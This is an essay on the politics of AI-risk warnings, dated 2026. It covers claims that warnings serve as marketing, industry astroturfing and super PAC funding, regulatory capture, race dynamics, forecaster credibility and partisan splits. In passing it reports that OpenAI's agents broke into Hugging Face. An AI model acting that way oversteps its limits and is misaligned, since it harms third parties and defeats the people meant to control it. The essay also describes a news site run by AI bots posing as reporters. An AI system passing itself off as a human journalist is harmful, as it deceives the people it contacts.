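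Showing that someone benefits from warning about AI risk would not settle whether the danger is real. A smoke-alarm salesman profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recalls the engineers who warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle Challenger's rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Price concludes that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He also thinks people should ignore attacks on a warner's motives unless those motives affect the warner's credibility.

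That exception covers many cases here, because a company head who could gain billions is a less credible witness than an engineer who could lose his job. Price's rule also gives us reason only to pay attention to a danger. It does not help anyone choose between two laws that would enrich different companies.

### Do warnings advertise the product?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, answers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that investors would pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that people who hear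 AI could wipe out civilization are likely to believe it can also handle routine office work.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, thinks the sales pitch is aimed at governments. Its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), contrasts AI with tobacco in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear power companies always played down the risk of a catastrophe. AI executives instead play up the risk, which Kayser-Bril argues lets them present themselves as the only people who can control what they have made.

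Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the open letter of March 2023, because none of the executives who called for a pause then paused. Elon Musk, who signed it and soon announced his own AI company, fits the argument well. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Kayser-Bril also credits the extinction statement of that May to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who only signed it. He doubts that executives planned any of this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

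There is little direct evidence that fear of AI sells anything. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. If companies believed that fear attracted customers, they would presumably use some of it in their advertisements. Fear might still attract investors while it puts customers off. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, so its warnings clearly didn't ruin it, though they may not have helped either. Before the sale, Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’* described the warnings as a source of uncertainty, because a slowdown could save billions in training costs but let rivals catch up. Researchers could show investors the same company with and without its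 warnings and ask what they would pay, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

It is easier to judge whether the people giving the warnings mean them. Some gave the same warnings when they had no AI product to sell. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio still have no product to sell. They may gain attention from their warnings, but they don't make money when Anthropic's valuation rises.

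A company's willingness to act against its own interests is another sign of sincerity. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised the Trump White House on AI, has demanded this of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down, Sacks replied that the two companies should simply slow down themselves. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they carried on at full speed, he wrote, everyone would know the talk was a bid for favourable regulation or an "election-season psyop".

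Anthropic met part of this demand in November, when it announced the delay in training its next model. But Sacks had also explained why a company might slow down out of self-interest. The company could face enormous claims for damages if its product enabled a serious cyberattack, and after the break-in at Hugging Face its customers would want reliable models more than powerful ones. If he is right, a delay is weaker evidence of altruism than it seems. Anthropic also announced its delay after selling its shares, when bad news could no longer lower the price buyers paid.

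Serazio thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not", so this evidence about sincerity doesn't refute his view. It does count against the stronger claim that executives invented the danger to make money.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price quotes the editorial and replies that good regulation has to deal with both present and future dangers, and that decisions about today's systems limit what anyone can do about later ones.

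Kayser-Bril thinks the distraction has already worked. American government documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 listed many risks of AI, but never the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the sentence about extinction in a speech and then praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. But events would look much the same if ChatGPT had convinced officials that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought, and companies had lobbied against the act with ordinary arguments about cost.

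Readers' concern is easier to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI's threats to human existence, a second read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would all read alike. They published their hypotheses in advance, so they could not change them to fit the results.

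The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Change in the first test | Change in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
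| AI is capable of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, could be chance |
| Present harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

The headlines about existential threats made people take those threats a little more seriously. The average rise was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single point. When the June participants rated the same thing on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

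The fall of 0.42 in May is the result that supports the critics, since it suggests that people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. If this had been the only test, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the probability was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. When they repeated the question in the larger June experiment, they found a small change in the opposite direction, so the May result was probably a fluke.

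In the June repetition, however, each person rated all the statements about present harms, whereas in May each person had rated only one, chosen at random. People who have just rated a list of present harms have them firmly in mind, so the June experiment is a poor test of whether people forget about them.

The experiments also can't show what happens in newsrooms and legislatures. A reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes without worrying less about either, but editors and legislative committees have to choose because they have limited space and time. Evidence about institutions is patchier. President Biden's order of October 2023 covered fraud, bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Two months earlier, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, far more than its previous grant.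 But three of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley Park summit that November dealt with catastrophic dangers. This evidence shows that present harms still got attention and money after the warnings of 2023, but not how much they would have got without those warnings.

### Industry money

The best-documented attempt to change the subject presented Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 offered creators $5,000 per video to promote this message on behalf of Build American AI, a non-profit that opposes strict regulation. According to *The Influence Machine*, the agency wanted creators of "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content and supplied sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. Viewers would have heard the message as a familiar person's opinion, without learning that it was paid for.

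SM4 also made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers in politics, and she wrote about the campaign in *WIRED* in May. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, quotes her report that an SM4 employee described the aim as a subtle shift in public debate. The campaign is an example of astroturfing, which means hiding the sponsor of a message so that it seems to come from ordinary citizens. The offers are good evidence of what the campaign intended, but not of how many creators accepted or whether any viewer was persuaded.

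Build American AI belongs to the network around Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent heavily in the midterms. When the network launched with $100 million, Fortune (2025) reported that it would support politicians friendly to AI and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Super PACs have to name their donors, so the public can see who paid for most of this. Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving exactly $25 million in the first three months of 2026, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) traces all of it to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) puts the total from the launch to the end of March at $75.5 million. More than 99% of that came from four people: Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna,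 who gave $25 million.

In April the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, but part of that was pledges, and not all of them were kept. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million because OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law.

Political groups can disclose their donors and still hide why they are running an ad. The network's ads against Bores accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's main donors, according to NOTUS. Voters who looked up the sponsor would have found a group called Think Big, whose name gives no hint that its backers actually opposed Bores over a law on AI.

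*The Wire by Acutus* is a news site with no named editors or reporters. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from "Michael Chen", supposedly one of its reporters, and forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, found no sign that Chen existed. A detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as written entirely by AI and another 28% as written partly by AI. Such programs make mistakes, but the site's public code also contained a button for generating a draft and instructions for an "AI interviewer". The site published 42 of the articles even though its own automated review had marked them as needing revision.

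About 15% of the articles were about AI. These criticised Anthropic, states that regulate AI, and campaigners who want to slow AI down. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email from the same "Michael Chen" about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

Johnston connects the site to Leading the Future indirectly. The head of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs promoted the site's articles. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and the head of Targeted Victory co-founded Leading the Future. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* calls the link to OpenAI "not a smoking gun", which is fair, because these ties do not prove that anyone ordered an article. Leading the Future revealed more when it replied that a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. So money from the network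 probably reached the site, though the network's leaders may not have known.

Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) calls the site a dismal failure with almost no traffic. The site published nothing new after Johnston exposed it.

Obsolete describes a later investigation in which Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. One mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of them and posted violent threats, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the link is right, somebody paid to make opponents of AI look dangerous, which is worse than hiding a sponsor.

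OpenAI says that it has given no money to Leading the Future or Build American AI and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. The super PAC's filings are consistent with this, but Build American AI does not have to name its donors. In a text message to a journalist in June, its director called OpenAI a funder, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, although he says he no longer helps run it. OpenAI can truthfully say that it doesn't direct the network, but people who work in Washington say politicians there treat the network's wishes as OpenAI's.

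### The donors behind AI safety advocacy

Campaigners for stricter rules had at least as much money in the midterms. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. One of the super PACs tied to the non-profit raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

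Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top issue in AI policy, but it does not name all its donors. *The Influence Machine* reports that Anthropic gave the group its first $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Yet by the spring Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, so that money must have come from donors the public can't identify.

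| Organisation | What it wants | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter rules | Donors and spending, in federal filings | Little about its own donors |
| Build American AI | Lighter rules | Some transfers from Leading the Future | Its other donors, and the creators it pays |
| Public First's super PACs | Stricter rules | Donors and spending, in federal filings | Who first gave the money that Public First Action passes on |
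| Public First Action | Stricter rules | Anthropic's contributions | Its other donors |

The safety side, judged by its main organisation, therefore tells the public less about its donors than the industry side does. Yet the known cases of fake reporters and secretly sponsored posts come from the industry side. That may be partly because people have looked more closely there, since Johnston's organisation exists to investigate AI companies. One reader of his article complained that *Model Republic*, which published it, did not disclose its own funders.

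Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also pay creators. A sponsor that announces its programme, as the institute does, is easier to hold to account than one that works through an agency. Still, viewers learn about the payment only if the video mentions it, and nobody seems to have systematically counted how many videos do. Both sides could meet the same standard by having creators say in the video who paid them and whether the sponsor saw the script.

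Wealthy people fund many of the groups that comment on AI risk in the press. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, adds up grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended in 2025. The grants include $516,000 for Encode, $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, took part in that round, and his philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

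The fund publishes these grants, so a hostile newsletter could list them. But a reader who sees Kokotajlo or Encode quoted as an independent voice will rarely know that one of their funders invested in Anthropic. The connection doesn't obviously slant their statements in Anthropic's favour. Kokotajlo predicts that AI companies may lose control of what they build, and Tallinn's investment would be worth more if governments ignored his warning.

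### Was the September alarm organised?

In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Amuse on X sets out the case for this in detail. Coxon posted his warning at 8:04 p.m. on 8 September from an account with almost no history, and it drew more than 123 million views within a day. The *Wall Street Journal* had published an article about the resignation 18 minutes earlier. The first three people to repost the warning with a comment, all within 15 minutes, were Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. Wilcox adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon.

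The timing is good evidence that Coxon prepared his announcement and told a newspaper in advance. People with something important to announce often do that, and a 27-year-old about to attack his employer would be wise to get professional help. Calvin, Kokotajlo and Wildeford may have known what was coming, or they may follow AI news closely. Even if they knew, they posted under their own names and their jobs were public, so this would be coordination rather than astroturfing.

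The evidence does not show that Anthropic or its investors ran the operation. Amuse on X admits that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Coxon accused Anthropic itself of gambling with people's lives, weeks before the company hoped to sell shares. Its owners would have had little reason to arrange that accusation unless they shared Serazio's view of what attracts investors.

Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, reposted an editorial that argues more broadly that public relations has no accidents, so a sudden panic about AI "can't be organic". No event could disprove this, because any story that spreads would count as proof of an organiser. The editorial also lists warnings that Hawking and others gave years earlier, none of which caused a panic. If organisation were enough, the well-organised statements of 2023 should have drawn as much attention as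 Coxon did. Obsolete similarly argues that if money alone could produce a hundred million views in a day, the industry could afford to buy itself a better image.

Some investors also believe that China pays Americans to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the theory has spread quickly among wealthy people in Silicon Valley "despite a lack of evidence". Most Americans already opposed having a data centre nearby, so China would have had little need to pay them.

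### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to protect themselves from competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a body that would test models before release, an idea he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited in line.

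The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose a rule made every AI developer spend $50 million a year on testing and paperwork (the numbers here are invented). A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose a thousandth of it, but a start-up with $50 million would lose all of it. The large company might gain from the rule despite paying the same amount, because some of its future competitors would never appear. Wilcox points to other policies that would suit Anthropic, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China and suspicion of models that anyone can download and run.

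Lonsdale made the same accusation on 25 September, saying that people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI were funding outside groups that want stronger regulation. He is an investor in Anthropic, according to Brock (2026) in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*, and criticising a company he partly owns makes him more credible. But he had also given money to Leading the Future, a group that wants weaker regulation. Its largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, invest in AI companies that would bear the cost of any rules. They gave $116 million to political causes in this election cycle, mostly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues.

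Two facts count against the idea that the biggest companies are jointly seeking regulation to keep others out. First, Altman told the Senate in 2023 that the most powerful AI systems should need a licence, the sort of rule that would protect an established company, but OpenAI had stopped asking for it by early 2025. Its president then became one of the main donors to efforts against strict rules. Second, lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York did by applying its AI law only to large developers, and Leading the Future's network still campaigned to defeat the law's architect.

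The charge is more serious when it concerns Amodei's September proposal that the leading companies agree to slow down together. Competitors who agree to hold back their products are ordinarily a cartel. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals would catch up, so the leaders have a commercial reason to want everyone else bound too. They may also have a safety reason, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a smaller company builds it. Sacks asked why the leaders need outside evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

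A limit that starts at the level of the leading companies' newest models would help distinguish the two motives, because it would restrain those companies and let their rivals catch up. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own research goes further, because it applies only to Anthropic. But a two-week delay is a minor burden for a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

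## Can raising the alarm make things worse?

A sincere warning about AI can still do harm. Some listeners may decide to build the dangerous technology themselves before someone worse does, and governments may race for it. A warning that does not come true by the predicted date can discredit later ones. Frightened people may also give up, divide along party lines or, in the worst case, turn to violence.

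### Attracting builders

Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* to persuade people that advanced AI could be disastrous, and two of its admirers later co-founded OpenAI. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised it in a February 2015 blog post about the threat from superhuman machine intelligence.

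Three months later Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He also proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

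In June Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would create the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk answered "Agree on all", according to the court document in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. OpenAI launched that December, and its backers said they would spend up to $1 billion. Fortune (2015) reported the launch alongside a talk Bostrom gave that March, in which he doubted that people could keep a superintelligent AI contained.

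The emails show how a warning about AI can lead someone to build it. Altman believed that AI was dangerous but that nobody could prevent it, so he concluded that a careful group should build it first. Someone who accepted the danger but thought governments could stop AI might have campaigned for a treaty instead. Altman's May email doesn't mention Bostrom, so it is better evidence of this reasoning than of the influence of his book *Superintelligence*. Transformer says the book "partially motivated" OpenAI's founding, which seems about right.

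Rivalry was another motive. Musk has said OpenAI exists because Larry Page, then head of Google, did not take AI safety seriously enough. In a later email to Musk, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work.) They noted that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create such a dictatorship. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report that Musk also backed plans to make OpenAI a for-profit business and insisted it needed billions of dollars to be relevant compared with Google. Musk was ambitious enough that he might have entered the field even if nobody had frightened him about AI.

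AI would have advanced without OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before Bostrom's book came out, and in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Some company would probably have released a powerful chatbot within a few years. But OpenAI's founding probably made that happen sooner and increased the number of competitors. Google rushed out its own chatbot in response to ChatGPT, former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI.

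Transformer reports that Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared AI companies to oil companies. He said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something was going wrong.

Most of this harm has probably already happened. Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion is a better advertisement for building AI than any frightening book, so investors would learn little from a new warning. Warnings can still lead talented people to join an AI company in the hope of making it safer. Communicators can answer Altman's argument directly by explaining to these people that another careful company is also another competitor. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the argument in six words, but it helps only if readers believe it.

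### Encouraging a race

Governments can reason as Altman did. Officials who hear that superintelligence could end humanity also learn that some experts expect it to be the most powerful technology in history. They may worry less about the danger than about another country getting that power.

The original Manhattan Project began partly with a warning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known this. However, the letter at first led to small research grants, and a 1941 British report on how to make a bomb did more to speed up the American work.

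*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, disaster can become more likely when more teams compete or when they are more hostile to one another. It also becomes more likely when teams know more about everyone's progress, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

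A simpler example shows how a warning could either start or prevent a race. Suppose two countries can each develop AI carefully or rush. If both are careful, each has an even chance of getting it first, and nothing goes wrong. If only one rushes, it will be first, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that hurts both countries equally. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and apply when the other country is careful.

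| What the country believes | Expected result if it is careful | Expected result if it rushes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first is worth 20, a disaster costs 100 | 50% × 20 = 10 | 90% × 20 − 10% × 100 = 8 | Be careful |
| Being first is worth 40, a disaster costs 100 | 50% × 40 = 20 | 90% × 40 − 10% × 100 = 26 | Rush |
| Being first is worth 40, a disaster costs 200 | 50% × 40 = 20 | 90% × 40 − 10% × 200 = 16 | Be careful |

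Most warnings about superintelligence make both the prize and the disaster seem larger, so their effect depends on which the listener remembers. In the example, persuasion fails if the country expects its rival to rush. Being careful would then give up the prize without preventing the disaster, so rushing is better whatever the country believes about the danger. Fear of a disaster helps only if each government can also check what the other is doing.

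In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that the language of an AI race is risky even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes governments less willing to cooperate and more willing to cut corners. Statements by American leaders offer some support for this. In the interview where he mentioned reading *AI 2027*, J. D. Vance said he did not know whether a pause was possible, because China might not pause too. President Trump has since rejected a slowdown for much the same reason.

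But the United States and China were competing over AI before the prominent warnings. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Companies also have commercial reasons to talk about China, and some of that talk is paid messaging. In September 2026, after the most alarming warnings so far, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. This is a small step, but it suggests that neither government sees AI only as a prize.

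Communicators can reduce this risk by stressing that a country can lose control of its own AI, in which case being first would not benefit it. They should also be careful about the demands they attach to calls for restraint. Dario Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls made it easy for Chinese state media to dismiss his call for a slowdown. There may be good reasons for the controls, but an offer of mutual restraint is harder to believe when it comes with a demand that would leave one side weaker. American audiences can accept mutual restraint, to judge by the conservative men in the Engagious dial tests who favoured a binding international agreement.

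### Losing credibility

In mid-2023 some people in the AI safety community worried that their campaign had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would spend those years enjoying useful products and dealing with smaller harms. By 2028 the warnings of 2023 might look as foolish as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that many people remember as a failed prediction of collapse. Politicians who had backed the warnings would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached.

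Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that nobody would laugh at people who had worried about it. The sceptics answered that impressive products might reassure the public instead. If people used AI every day and nothing terrible happened, they would conclude that it was safe.

Some predictions and warnings from prominent voices in AI had already proved premature. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and critics still quote him. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

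Research on tornado warnings suggests that false alarms can lead to more deaths. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in places with different records of false alarms. Where the share of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between places, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise similar tornadoes. But tornado warnings differ from warnings about AI in that they come several times a year and tell people to take shelter within minutes. Some later surveys about tornadoes also found that people's reactions depended little on the local record of false alarms.

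The fear of 2023 has not come true so far. The warnings of September 2026 still reached the public and alarmed Congress. Amodei thought interest had dipped in between, and if so, events did much to revive it. The break-in at Hugging Face made the old warnings look early rather than wrong. It frightened people but did little damage, and nobody can count on another incident like that.

Several of the recent warnings came with dates, so the next test is close. The period in which Amodei warned of an internet-wide botnet ends in September 2027. Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act, which runs out soon afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

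How much a missed prediction should lower a listener's trust in the forecaster depends on how confident the prediction was. The table shows this for a listener who starts out thinking it equally likely that the forecaster has the odds right or that the true chance of the event is only 5%. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The numbers are invented.

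| Chance the forecaster gave | Listener's belief that the odds were right, if the event does not happen | The same, if it does happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

If an event doesn't happen, careful listeners will lose almost no trust in a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance, but almost all trust in one who gave it 95%. If it does happen, the forecaster gains very little credibility from having said 95% instead of 50%. Real listeners are less careful, and many would remember Kokotajlo's 50% as a plain prediction. He can make that mistake less likely by repeating the number whenever he gives the date.

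A warning can also look false because it worked. Before 1 January 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that could not handle the new date. Little broke, and many people decided that the danger had never existed. If testing or a slowdown prevents an AI disaster, campaigners will have the same difficulty. They can say in advance what they expect to happen with and without the measures they propose. They can also admit that they don't know when the most dangerous systems will arrive. This makes the warning sound less urgent, but it is true, and the possibility that those systems arrive soon is still a reason to act.

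### Making people feel helpless

The FrameWorks Institute complains that utopian and apocalyptic stories both make AI seem inevitable, and the same criticism applies to some people who want to regulate it. In an essay for The Contrarian, the institute cites Senator Chris Van Hollen's remark that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with fast-moving AI risks. It objects that a voter who hears this may conclude that there is no point in asking the Senate for help.

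The claim began with *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021), a study based on two-hour interviews with 25 Americans about technology and its use in policing, child welfare and health care. The interviewees assumed that AI always gets better. Some thought it almost inevitable that AI would replace people, while others saw replacement as something to avoid. FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that the sample was too small to be statistically representative. The interviews also took place in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

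FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on much larger tests, with more than 8,200 people in total:

- a pilot survey of 250 people on how to define AI,
- 100 short interviews and six focus groups of six people each,
- three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, between July 2022 and March 2023.

In the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a short message about AI or nothing. Everyone then answered questions, including some about whether the government, companies or society as a whole could realistically reduce bias in AI, which is a reasonable way to measure hope. But according to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, every message was about how AI works and the bias in it, and none described an apocalypse or a utopia. So the experiments can't show that either story makes people feel helpless, or that people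 who feel helpless stop supporting regulation.

Evidence on agency comes mainly from the interviews and focus groups. Some participants first said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When the researchers told them that AI finds patterns in data and is not conscious, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something people control. In the pilot survey, 21% said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI.

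This advice is awkward for anyone worried about loss of control. The FrameWorks Institute counts it as a success when its definition corrects "the idea that AI is an intelligent being that poses an existential threat". But few people who warn about AI think it needs to be conscious to be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they were aware of anything. A listener who becomes more hopeful because AI is not conscious still does not understand the warning. The institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also tells campaigners not to describe AI as having intentions. That was sensible advice for the prediction software of 2020, which scored patients and defendants, but it makes systems that pursue goals over many steps harder to explain. Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language made little or no difference to readers' views anyway.

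Other evidence on helplessness is mixed. *The Day After* left people both more pessimistic and more willing to act, and the most frightening article in the Oxford experiment increased support for a pause the most. These findings suggest that fear doesn't usually make people resigned, though neither study tracked people's behavior for long.

Campaigners who expect superintelligence to be deadly have reached some of the institute's conclusions on their own. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, tells its volunteers that fatalism is comfortable because people without hope don't have to do anything. It advises them to say that AGI is not inevitable and that countries have banned technologies before. In 1995, for example, countries agreed on a treaty banning laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

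A communicator can keep the useful part of the FrameWorks advice without playing down the danger. For example, "Five companies are building this, and Congress could require them to prove it is safe" identifies who is responsible and what could be done, while "Superintelligence is coming" leaves out both. Altman's 2015 email is another reason to avoid presenting AI as inevitable, because he argued for building it partly on the grounds that nobody could stop it.

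### Splitting the public by party

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* uses climate change as a cautionary example. Many Americans became more sceptical of human-caused warming as the evidence for it grew stronger. The essay attributes this to motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what we would like to believe, and to the social rewards for agreeing with our friends. More evidence may not change people's minds once an opinion shows which side they are on.

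In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans said so, a gap of more than 30 points.

Americans have not split over AI as they have over climate change. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), reporting on the October 2025 survey about risks and trust in scientists, calls AI "not a polarized issue" and found similar trends in 2022. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, Republicans were at first more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited. In Politico's poll of September 2026, left and right had similar views of the most extreme danger but were 14 points apart on a pause. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap between the parties on whether AI was developing too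 quickly. These gaps might be the beginning of a split like the one over climate, or they might reflect older disagreements, because conservatives tend to distrust regulation of any industry. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions for several years to tell.

Cues from politicians could push opinion either way. Republicans still hear conflicting cues about AI, whereas by 2010 few prominent Republicans supported climate campaigners.

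Congress can pass laws despite a party split, as it did in 2022 when it passed its largest climate law without a single Republican vote. But a split would hurt AI campaigners more than climate campaigners, because both a treaty with China and an override of a Trump veto would need two-thirds of the Senate.

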